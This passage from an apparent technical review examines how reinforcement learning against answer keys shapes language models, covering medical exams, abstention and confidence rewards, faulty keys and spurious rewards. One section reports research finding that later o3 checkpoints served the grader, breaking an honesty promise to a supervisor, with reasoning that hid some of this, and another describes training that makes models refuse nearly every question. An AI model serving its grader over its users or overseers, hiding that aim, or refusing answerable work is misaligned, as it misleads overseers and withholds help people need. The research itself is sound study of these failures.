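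The theorem's premise seems to hold even for exams, because Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as accurate and complete, and such reasoning nearly always ends in the right answer. But a small model may rarely produce it. Suppose 5% of rollouts on a hard question are fully sound and always right, and the rest narrow the options to two and guess. The premise holds, since sound rollouts are right 100% of the time and flawed ones 50%. Yet about 90% of the rewarded rollouts are flawed, and each gets the same positive advantage as a sound one. If the question had no options and flawed reasoning succeeded once in 100 attempts, only 16% of the rewarded rollouts would be flawed.

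The premise fails when "sound" reasoning includes honest but incomplete attempts, which are most of what a learner produces. On hard questions, these attempts can reach the right answer less often than eliminating options does. Training then discourages them, even though they might have developed into complete reasoning. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail. A model may have a bias from pretraining that happens to give right answers, and the reward would strengthen it.

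The same mathematics applies to any feature of a response that correlates with right answers. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why responses grow longer during training on math problems, where longer solutions are more often correct. It also fits the shorter responses in Med-RLVR, where extra reasoning may have added little accuracy.

### What specialists saw

Judging medical reasoning requires medical knowledge, but few researchers have asked experts to do it. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, found only a handful of studies on how these models reason. According to the review, clinicians who read the reasoning notice things that standard scores don't measure, but this takes too much expert time to do on a large scale. In two 2026 studies, specialists compared responses from before and after GRPO without knowing which were which. Neither study used exam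 questions, but both rewarded models for matching fixed labels, much as training on an answer key does.

The more favourable result comes from radiology. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three models of up to 8 billion parameters to list the diseases mentioned in chest X-ray reports. They first used supervised finetuning on the disease labels, then applied GRPO with rewards for correct labels and format. Two radiologists compared explanations from before and after GRPO for 50 reports. One preferred the later version in 30 cases and the earlier version in 17. The other preferred the later version in 18 cases and the earlier version in 11, and had no preference in 21. If neither version were better, a simple sign test would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time for the first radiologist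 and 27% for the second, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The baseline in this study was also weak. Finetuning on labels alone had made the models worse at explaining their answers, and Llama-3.1-8B had stopped giving reasons at all. GRPO partly restored this ability, helped by a format reward that required some reasoning. The radiologists did not compare the GRPO-trained models with the original ones. When Wei and colleagues instead finetuned the models on a small set of written explanations, automated scores for the reasoning were higher than after GRPO.

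The second study found a slight change in the other direction. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to train OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model based on Llama 3. They first trained it on treatment decisions with written reasoning, then used GRPO to reward it for matching the recorded type of infertility, treatment, drug regimen and starting dose. Two specialists in reproductive medicine rated its responses to 100 cases.

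| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of three decisions | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Reasoning, out of 5 | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Feasibility of the treatment, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Accuracy of the diagnosis, out of 5 | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Ratings that flagged irrelevant or wrong content | 18.5% | 15.0% |

Liu, Long and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox", in which a model becomes more accurate while doctors trust it less, though they describe the clinical findings as exploratory. The data support a weaker conclusion. Accuracy rose by less than half a point, so there was little improvement for the ratings to contradict. None of the three differences in ratings was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the specialists flagged slightly less unsupported content after GRPO. The two specialists, both co-authors of the study, agreed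 little better than chance on exact scores. In direct comparisons, one preferred the earlier version 77.5% of the time and the other 54%.

People can also prefer one model's reasoning when it is no more correct than another's. In *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (2025), doctors compared the reasoning of DeepMedix-R1, a medical imaging model trained by reinforcement learning, with that of the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They preferred DeepMedix-R1 about three quarters of the time, and it scored higher for completeness (0.86 versus 0.77), but both models scored 0.75 for correctness.

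This makes judgments by other AI models harder to interpret. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the reasoning of a model trained on outcomes with the original model's and preferred the trained model's in 84% of 50 comparisons. The trained model's explanations were generally more detailed and more closely tied to the course of the patient's illness, but no clinician checked whether they were also more often true.

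### Whether a model learns to serve the grader

All the shortcuts described so far could arise without the model knowing it is being scored. A more capable model might learn to work out which answer the grader will reward and give that one. On an exam question, it would choose the drug it expected the key to list, even if it believed another was better for the patient. As long as the key is right, its answers would look the same as those of a model that is trying to help.

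Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards one way of writing code, while users prefer another. For the second copy, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do ordinary coding tasks. If each follows what it has learned about the grader, the model is what the researchers call reward-seeking. They measure the difference as

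$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the model uses a feature, such as double quotation marks, when it believes that the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the alternative, and $p_2$ is how often it uses the same feature when it believes the reverse. Each logarithm is called a logit. A positive difference means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. On short coding tasks, it identified that party every time.

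They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
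|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The written reasoning showed only part of this behaviour. On tests designed to provoke it, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of responses but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

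This experiment differs greatly from training a small model on medical exams. The o3 run was general capability training at a large company, and the tests involved code and promises. Coding tasks often contain visible signs of the grader, such as test files, whereas an exam prompt shows only a question and its options. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The early answers in Med-RLVR are not evidence of reward-seeking either, because a model can develop a rewarded habit without any concept of reward.

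The same method could be applied to an exam-trained model. One copy would be told that examiners favour an older drug and practising doctors a newer one, and the other copy would be told the reverse. If both copies favoured the examiners' choice, and more strongly after exam training than before, the training would have taught the model to give the answer it expects the key to mark correct.

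## Confidence and the choice not to answer

An answer key has no entry for "I don't know", so a model that is uncertain which antibiotic suits a pregnant patient gets no reward for abstaining but may get the full reward for guessing. A developer can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers or by rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately. These methods come from exams and forecasting, and group-based training can distort both.

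### Why a guess always pays

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's chosen answer is right. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, answering earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better at any confidence above zero, and even a blind guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 on average.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. They checked ten widely used tests and found that nine, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, give no credit for "I don't know". *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

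The 2025 paper makes a mathematical argument and reports no training runs, but it reprints a chart of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer letters closely matched how often those letters were right. Afterwards, they matched less well. GPT-4's reinforcement learning relied largely on human preferences, so the chart is only indirect evidence about training with answer keys.

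### Penalties and thresholds

Suppose a wrong answer costs $c$ points and abstaining still earns 0. Answering then pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\,c>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. This formula gives a penalty of 3 for a 75% threshold and 9 for a 90% threshold. They list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

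Exams with *formula scoring* use a much smaller penalty, $1/(k-1)$ for a question with $k$ options. A blind guess then earns nothing on average:

$$\frac{1}{k}-\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k-1}=0$$

The table shows the average score for answering a four-option question under three rules.

| What the model knows | Chance of being right | No penalty | Formula scoring, penalty 1/3 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
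| Nothing | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | −2.00 |
| One option is wrong | 33% | 0.33 | 0.11 | −1.67 |
| Two options are wrong | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| The answer, with some doubt | 75% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The answer, with little doubt | 90% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Formula scoring sets the confidence threshold for answering at $1/k$, so a model that can rule out even one option should guess. That is reasonable in an exam, where partial knowledge deserves some credit, but a doctor choosing a drug would want a much higher threshold.

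### What happens to the penalty in a group

When every rollout in a group answers, GRPO's rescaling of the rewards cancels the penalty for wrong answers. In variants that skip the division by the standard deviation, the penalty only makes every update larger. PPO's predicted reward can also offset part of a penalty, which may be why penalising wrong answers did not improve accuracy in Med-RLVR.

A single abstaining rollout changes this. Suppose that of four rollouts, one is right, two are wrong and one abstains. The table shows their advantages.

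| Penalty | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 3 | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, training discourages abstaining as strongly as it discourages answering wrongly. Training with a penalty of 3 makes abstaining more likely on this question, which the model answers correctly in only a third of its attempts.

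Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem when most rollouts abstain. Suppose seven of eight abstain and one answers, with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. A right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that every penalty acts like a penalty of 1 in such groups. The threshold for answering falls from the intended 75% to 50%, so training would encourage a model that is right 60% of the time to answer. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.875 and −2.625, which preserves the intended ratio of one to three.

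Some methods change the reward for abstaining instead. With +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is always 50%. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the abstention reward to the model's success rate on each question, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

### How training removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models still refuse after training that rewards only right answers. They used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 open-answer competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, often ones missing a necessary fact. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions in one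 set before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also refused less often after training.

To counter this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and rewarded the model on those only for refusing to answer. The table compares models trained with and without these problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
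|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% | 43% | 40% |
| Accuracy, AMC23 | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

The refusals on factual questions are hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues did not report results on answerable factual questions. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions may be refusing nearly all the answerable ones too.

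The remedy also teaches a model to recognize unanswerable problems but does not teach it to admit ignorance. Refusing an answerable problem earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was still the better strategy whenever a problem seemed answerable. Such training could teach a medical model to notice that a stem omits the patient's age, but it would not reward the model for declining a question about a drug it had never learned about.

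The right share of unanswerable questions is also hard to choose. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained agents that search for information before answering. With 10% unanswerable questions, the agent refused 6% of the time and its accuracy was 48.3%. With 30%, it refused 52% of the time and its accuracy fell to 30.5%.

### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

The patient question already has an option F, "none of the above", but choosing it means that all five listed drugs are wrong, not "I don't know". F is scored against the answer key like any other option. If an examiner removed nitrofurantoin from the list, a model that had learned the pharmacology could choose F with high confidence, while a model that had learned none of it would have no better reason to choose F than A.

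"None of the above" can test whether a model will reject a list of wrong answers, but choosing it doesn't reliably show that the model is unsure. In Raman and colleagues' tests, reasoning models picked it more than half the time when they weren't shown the question. A model needs a separate way to say it doesn't know, with its own reward. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) uses a multiple-choice prompt that states the points for each outcome and lets the model refuse by answering N.

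### Training on exam questions with an option to abstain

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test on exam questions in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They added "I don't know" to the four options of MedMCQA questions and trained two models with GRPO on about 8,000 examples. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer, and a fixed value $r$, which they varied, for abstaining. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is $2p-1$, which is higher than the reward for abstaining when $p$ exceeds $(1+r)/2$. Each result below gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

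| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first trained setting is equivalent to formula scoring, because a blind guess among four options earns −0.5 on average, the same as abstaining. As the theory predicts, neither model abstained at this setting. At the highest setting, Qwen answered 58% of the questions and got 82% of those right. As a share of all questions, its wrong answers were 17.0 percentage points lower than the untrained model's, and its right answers were 17.4 points lower. This change raises the average reward because the answers it gave up were right only about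 half the time, below the 65% threshold. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

Jha and colleagues had less success with open-ended mathematics. Granite almost never said "I don't know" to these problems before training, and it never did after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. GRPO can reinforce abstaining only if some rollouts abstain. At Granite's starting rates, up to 42% of groups of eight rollouts would contain an abstention on the medical questions, compared with about 0.2% in mathematics. Listing "I don't know" as an answer option helps the model try it. Supervised finetuning on examples that end in "I don't know" also made the model abstain in mathematics, but it then got fewer problems right.

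### When a model stops answering

Penalties for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain on every question, as Granite did. Before training, it got about 47% of the questions right when it had to answer, well below the 65% threshold, so answering everything was worth less than abstaining on everything. A perfectly selective model would still have answered the questions it knew. Qwen, at 67.5%, was slightly above the threshold and kept answering.

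Che and colleagues studied this collapse by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of open-ended factual questions on which answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 questions from a group that the model usually got right. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94 to 97% of them right.

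The hard questions had caused the refusals on the easy ones. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The same parameters determine whether the model answers either kind of question, so learning to refuse one kind can make it refuse the other. Once the model almost always refuses, it produces too few answers to learn that some would earn points. The penalty for moving away from the original model also weakens at that point. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

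A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way and recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but that was a single run. Che and colleagues also restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing, so a model that refuses in its own words might behave differently.

Stating the threshold in the prompt may not be enough either. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with Kalai and colleagues' instruction and a randomly chosen threshold for each question, but the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for teaching a model to use the stated threshold when deciding whether to answer.

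### Rewarding accurate confidence

The alternative is to make the model answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best average score for stating the true one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract one such rule, the *Brier score*, from the usual reward:

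$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward works out to

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model scores highest on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that the answer is right. A blind guess among four options scores 0.06 on average if the model states 25% confidence and −0.50 if it states 100%.

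Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can reward a model for choosing a wrong answer on purpose. A model that is 50% sure of its answer and says so would receive an average reward of −0.19. It could receive 0 by choosing an option it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would be easy on exam questions with absurd distractors. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded rules such as the Brier score avoid this problem.

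They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified form of GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks for short open answers drawn from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table includes the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which is 0 for perfect calibration. The six other tests include two multiple-choice sets, GPQA and CommonsenseQA, but the training used no multiple-choice questions.

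| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and made the stated confidence far more accurate. The model trained only on correctness was never trained to state its confidence, so it is a weak baseline. The separate model is a fairer comparison, and it performed nearly as well on both sets of tests. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large for a doctor who wants to rely on a 75% threshold.

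In the formula above, raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% increases the average reward by only 0.01, so the reward does little to encourage improvement on the model's hardest questions. Che and colleagues doubled the weight on correctness, which raises that gain to 0.11. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward and applied the threshold only afterwards. Coverage, the share of questions the model answered, rose from 47% to about 80% instead of collapsing.

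Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of gene experiments as probabilities, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division, while accuracy was about the same. When most rollouts predict success with high confidence, a failure spreads their scores widely, and dividing by that spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) finds that the division can also distort probabilities for questions with more than two possible outcomes. The same risk would arise if a model had to give a probability for each option on an exam.

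### Leaving the decision to a second model

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train another model to decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on open-ended factual questions with Qwen3-14B. They trained a selector to judge whether each answer was right, and tested it at thresholds of 65% and 85%. The baseline used the original model's judgment of its own answers, calibrated on 500 questions.

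On TriviaQA, the source of its training questions, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the baseline. Its error rate was lower, at 14.5% compared with 23.0%. The researchers' changes to reinforcement learning had no consistent benefit across three runs.

The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. It showed 9.5% of the answers, and 43% of those failed exact matching, which also rejects some correct answers that are worded differently. At these thresholds, its average score was slightly below zero, the score for never answering.

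## Wrong and disputed answer keys

If an answer key mistakenly lists ciprofloxacin for a pregnant patient, a model that correctly chooses nitrofurantoin earns no reward, and training makes it less likely to choose the safer drug. Expert exams contain errors like this, and also questions on which experts disagree. The damage to training depends less on the number of errors than on whether they follow a pattern.

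### How a key can fail

MMLU contains most kinds of failure. Gema, Leang and colleagues checked it by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Some of these failures are clerical. When a chemistry question ran over several lines in its source, the conversion to MMLU's format often put part of the question into option A and lost option D. The key to one logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing. The law questions assume American law without specifying a jurisdiction, and some machine-learning questions rely on knowledge that is now out of date. For a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, one reputable source supports the key and another contradicts it.

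The table applies these failures to invented versions of the patient question.

| Failure | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | The key has C instead of E | Punishes the right answer |
| Two defensible options | The list also includes fosfomycin, but only nitrofurantoin earns reward | Punishes an acceptable answer |
| Missing context | The stem omits the week of pregnancy | Rewards a lucky assumption |
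| Outdated knowledge | Guidelines changed after the exam | Rewards the old practice |
| Expert disagreement | Two specialist bodies recommend different drugs | Teaches one view as the only one |

### How often keys fail

Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found faults in more than 9% of the questions. Adjusting for the subjects' different sizes, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of the whole set is faulty. The faults include unclear questions as well as wrong keys, and they are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions had a fault and 33% had the wrong answer in the key. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on those without faults, which moved it from 16th place to first among the models compared.

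The 65% score of GPQA's original experts rises to 74% after discounting errors identified in retrospect, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. The remaining 26% is an upper limit on the share of bad keys, because the expert may have been wrong instead. The Diamond subset is cleaner because both experts had to agree with the key, but *FindTheFlaws* (2025) still marked 7 of its 198 questions as unreliable after new specialists disagreed with the question writers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to flag 6 of 165 Diamond questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to choose the same "wrong" option. Only a specialist can tell whether the key is bad or that option is an unusually good distractor.

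Estimates vary most for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Reviewers checked whether each question met the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the whole solution.

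| Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Unclear wording, no right option, several right options or a wrong key | 6.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, *FindTheFlaws* | New experts disagreed with the question's author | 3.5% |
| HLE, organisers' final audit | Auditors disputed the answer, after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers disputed the answer | About 18% |
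| The same HLE questions | At least one reviewer disputed the answer | 25% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry, audit by FutureHouse | The answer was wrong or misleading, judged by published research | About 29% |

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports the last of these audits, in which the research organisation FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from different thresholds for how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as disputed. The organisers also point out that some questions ask for the most plausible option listed, so an outside reviewer looking for a fully documented answer may reject a reasonable key.

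*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough revision so far. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the worked solution, and about half of the answers were valid among the 73% of questions that did not pass unchanged. That leaves roughly 900 answers, over a third of the exam, that were wrong or that the team could not confirm. On questions where the team changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Models had helped to find and repair the faults, so part of that rise may come from selecting questions on which models already disagreed with the key.

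HLE's high error rate is probably partly due to how its organisers chose the questions. They kept only those that leading models failed, and a wrong key causes a correct answer to be marked as a failure. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, of which 13,000 went on to human review. If 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and nearly all of those reached review, they would make up 16% of the 13,000. A developer who trains only on questions that a smaller model got wrong, as Akter and colleagues did, may also increase the share of wrong keys.

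### One wrong key in a group of eight

Suppose a clerical error changes the patient question's key from E to C. The model writes eight rollouts, and five choose nitrofurantoin, two ciprofloxacin and one ampicillin. GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with the right key | Advantage with the wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, nitrofurantoin | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| C, ciprofloxacin | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
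| A, ampicillin | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With the wrong key, the update makes all five sound rollouts less likely, including any reasoning in them that checked for pregnancy. It reinforces the two rollouts that overlooked the pregnancy, and weights each of them three times as heavily as a sound one.

The wrong key still pushes a better model toward C until the model almost never chooses it. If seven rollouts choose E and one chooses C, the mistaken one has an advantage of +2.65. If all eight choose E, every reward is zero and the key has no effect. A model that chooses C only 5% of the time will still choose it at least once in 34% of groups of eight.

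Clerical errors in the answer key do more harm in multiple-choice questions than in open-ended ones. If the key to an open-ended version of the question mistakenly read "insulin", no rollout would match it, but when insulin is a listed option, the model can guess it and earn reward.

### When learning slows, stalls or reverses

Whether such mistakes outweigh the correct keys over a whole training run depends on two rates. The *true-positive rate* is the share of right answers that earn reward, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that do. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies from October 2026, gives the average reward as

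$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Here $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tilde r$ is the reward the model receives. $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate, and $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers that go unrewarded. $J$, the measure Rad and colleagues used, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes $\rho^+$ and leaves a learning signal proportional to $J$. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

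| Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | $J$ | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | Normal learning |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | Slower learning |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No learning, only drift |
| 40% | 60% | −0.2 | Learning reverses |

If a share $e$ of an exam's keys is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the $n-1$ wrong options, then

$$J = (1-e)-\frac{e}{n-1}$$

For a four-option exam with 6.5% wrong keys, $J$ is 0.91. Learning would reverse only if more than 75% of the keys were wrong. Scattered errors do not all favour the same belief, so the correct keys outweigh them over many questions.

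Errors that share a misconception add up instead. Suppose 5% of an exam concerns infections in pregnancy, and 60% of the keys on that topic recommend the same outdated drug. Only 3% of the exam's keys are wrong, and $J$ for the whole exam is still 0.96. But on that topic, the keys reward the outdated drug 60% of the time and the right drug 40%. The model can recognise the topic from the stem, so it can learn the misconception there while improving on everything else, and the exam's average error rate would not reveal this.

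### Experiments with wrong rewards

Experiments on mathematics support the distinction. In a test described in *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. With 50% reversed, where $J$ is zero, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4, so the formula does not predict every model's behaviour.

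The kind of error also matters. With $J$ at 0.3, the programming model that Rad and colleagues trained reached 16.0% when most errors rejected good programs, 1.4 points more than when most accepted bad ones. Their theory predicts full recovery only if training omits the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty can make training settle at a lower level. Errors in an answer key may also do more harm than fresh random noise when a model trains on the same exam repeatedly, because a miskeyed question rewards the same wrong answer every time.

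Zhu and Kang tested errors closer to a shared misconception by replacing correct answers with wrong ones that the model itself tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Such errors are harmful because they reward answers the model already produces. An exam key that repeats a common medical mistake would probably do harm in the same way, since a model trained on human writing is likely to share the mistake. According to the survey, rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked against wrong keys.

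### Why the training log cannot expose the error

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how reward can rise while correctness falls. Let $p$ be the share of responses that earn reward and $q$ the share of those that are actually wrong. The share of correct responses is then $p(1-q)$, assuming that every correct response earns reward. Correctness falls while reward rises when

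$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p, \qquad \dot p > 0$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. If $p$ goes from 60% to 70% while $q$ goes from 10% to 30%, the reward curve looks healthy, but correct responses fall from 54% to 49%.

They also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal this. Two worlds could have the same questions, model and key, with the key right in one and wrong in the other. Both would produce the same responses and rewards, so no program given only the record could tell them apart. A miskeyed exam question also rejects right answers, which breaks the paper's assumption, but this only adds to the possibilities that the record cannot distinguish.

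The proof rules out a guarantee, but there can still be good reason to suspect a key. If several strong models independently reject a key, a specialist should check that question first. The developer needs information from outside the key. Moya and colleagues get it from audits that reveal whether some of the rewarded responses are correct, and they adjust the update accordingly. In their experiment with a language model, ordinary training raised reward but lowered correctness, and the adjustment reversed that decline.

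### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A cheaper method needs only the average error rates. Solving the equation for $r^*$ gives what researchers call the *backward correction*:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

If 10% of wrong answers earn reward and 20% of right answers do not, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A right answer then earns an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same averages a perfect key would give.

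The correction assumes that the developer knows both error rates, that $J$ is above zero, and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the question. It also magnifies random variation when $J$ is small. GRPO's rescaling within each group would cancel the correction, so the published methods apply it after that step, as *Checking the Checkers* notes. In mathematics, correction improved results by up to 6.7 points with learned reward models whose error rates the researchers had estimated from labelled examples.

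The third assumption fails for most faulty exam keys. On the miskeyed patient question, the corrected reward is still higher for ciprofloxacin than for nitrofurantoin, because the formula contains no information about which questions have wrong keys. Zhu and Kang found that a related correction failed on answers drawn from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

### Better scores from random and wrong rewards

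An answer key full of errors can also appear to work well, because some models improve whatever the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
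| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

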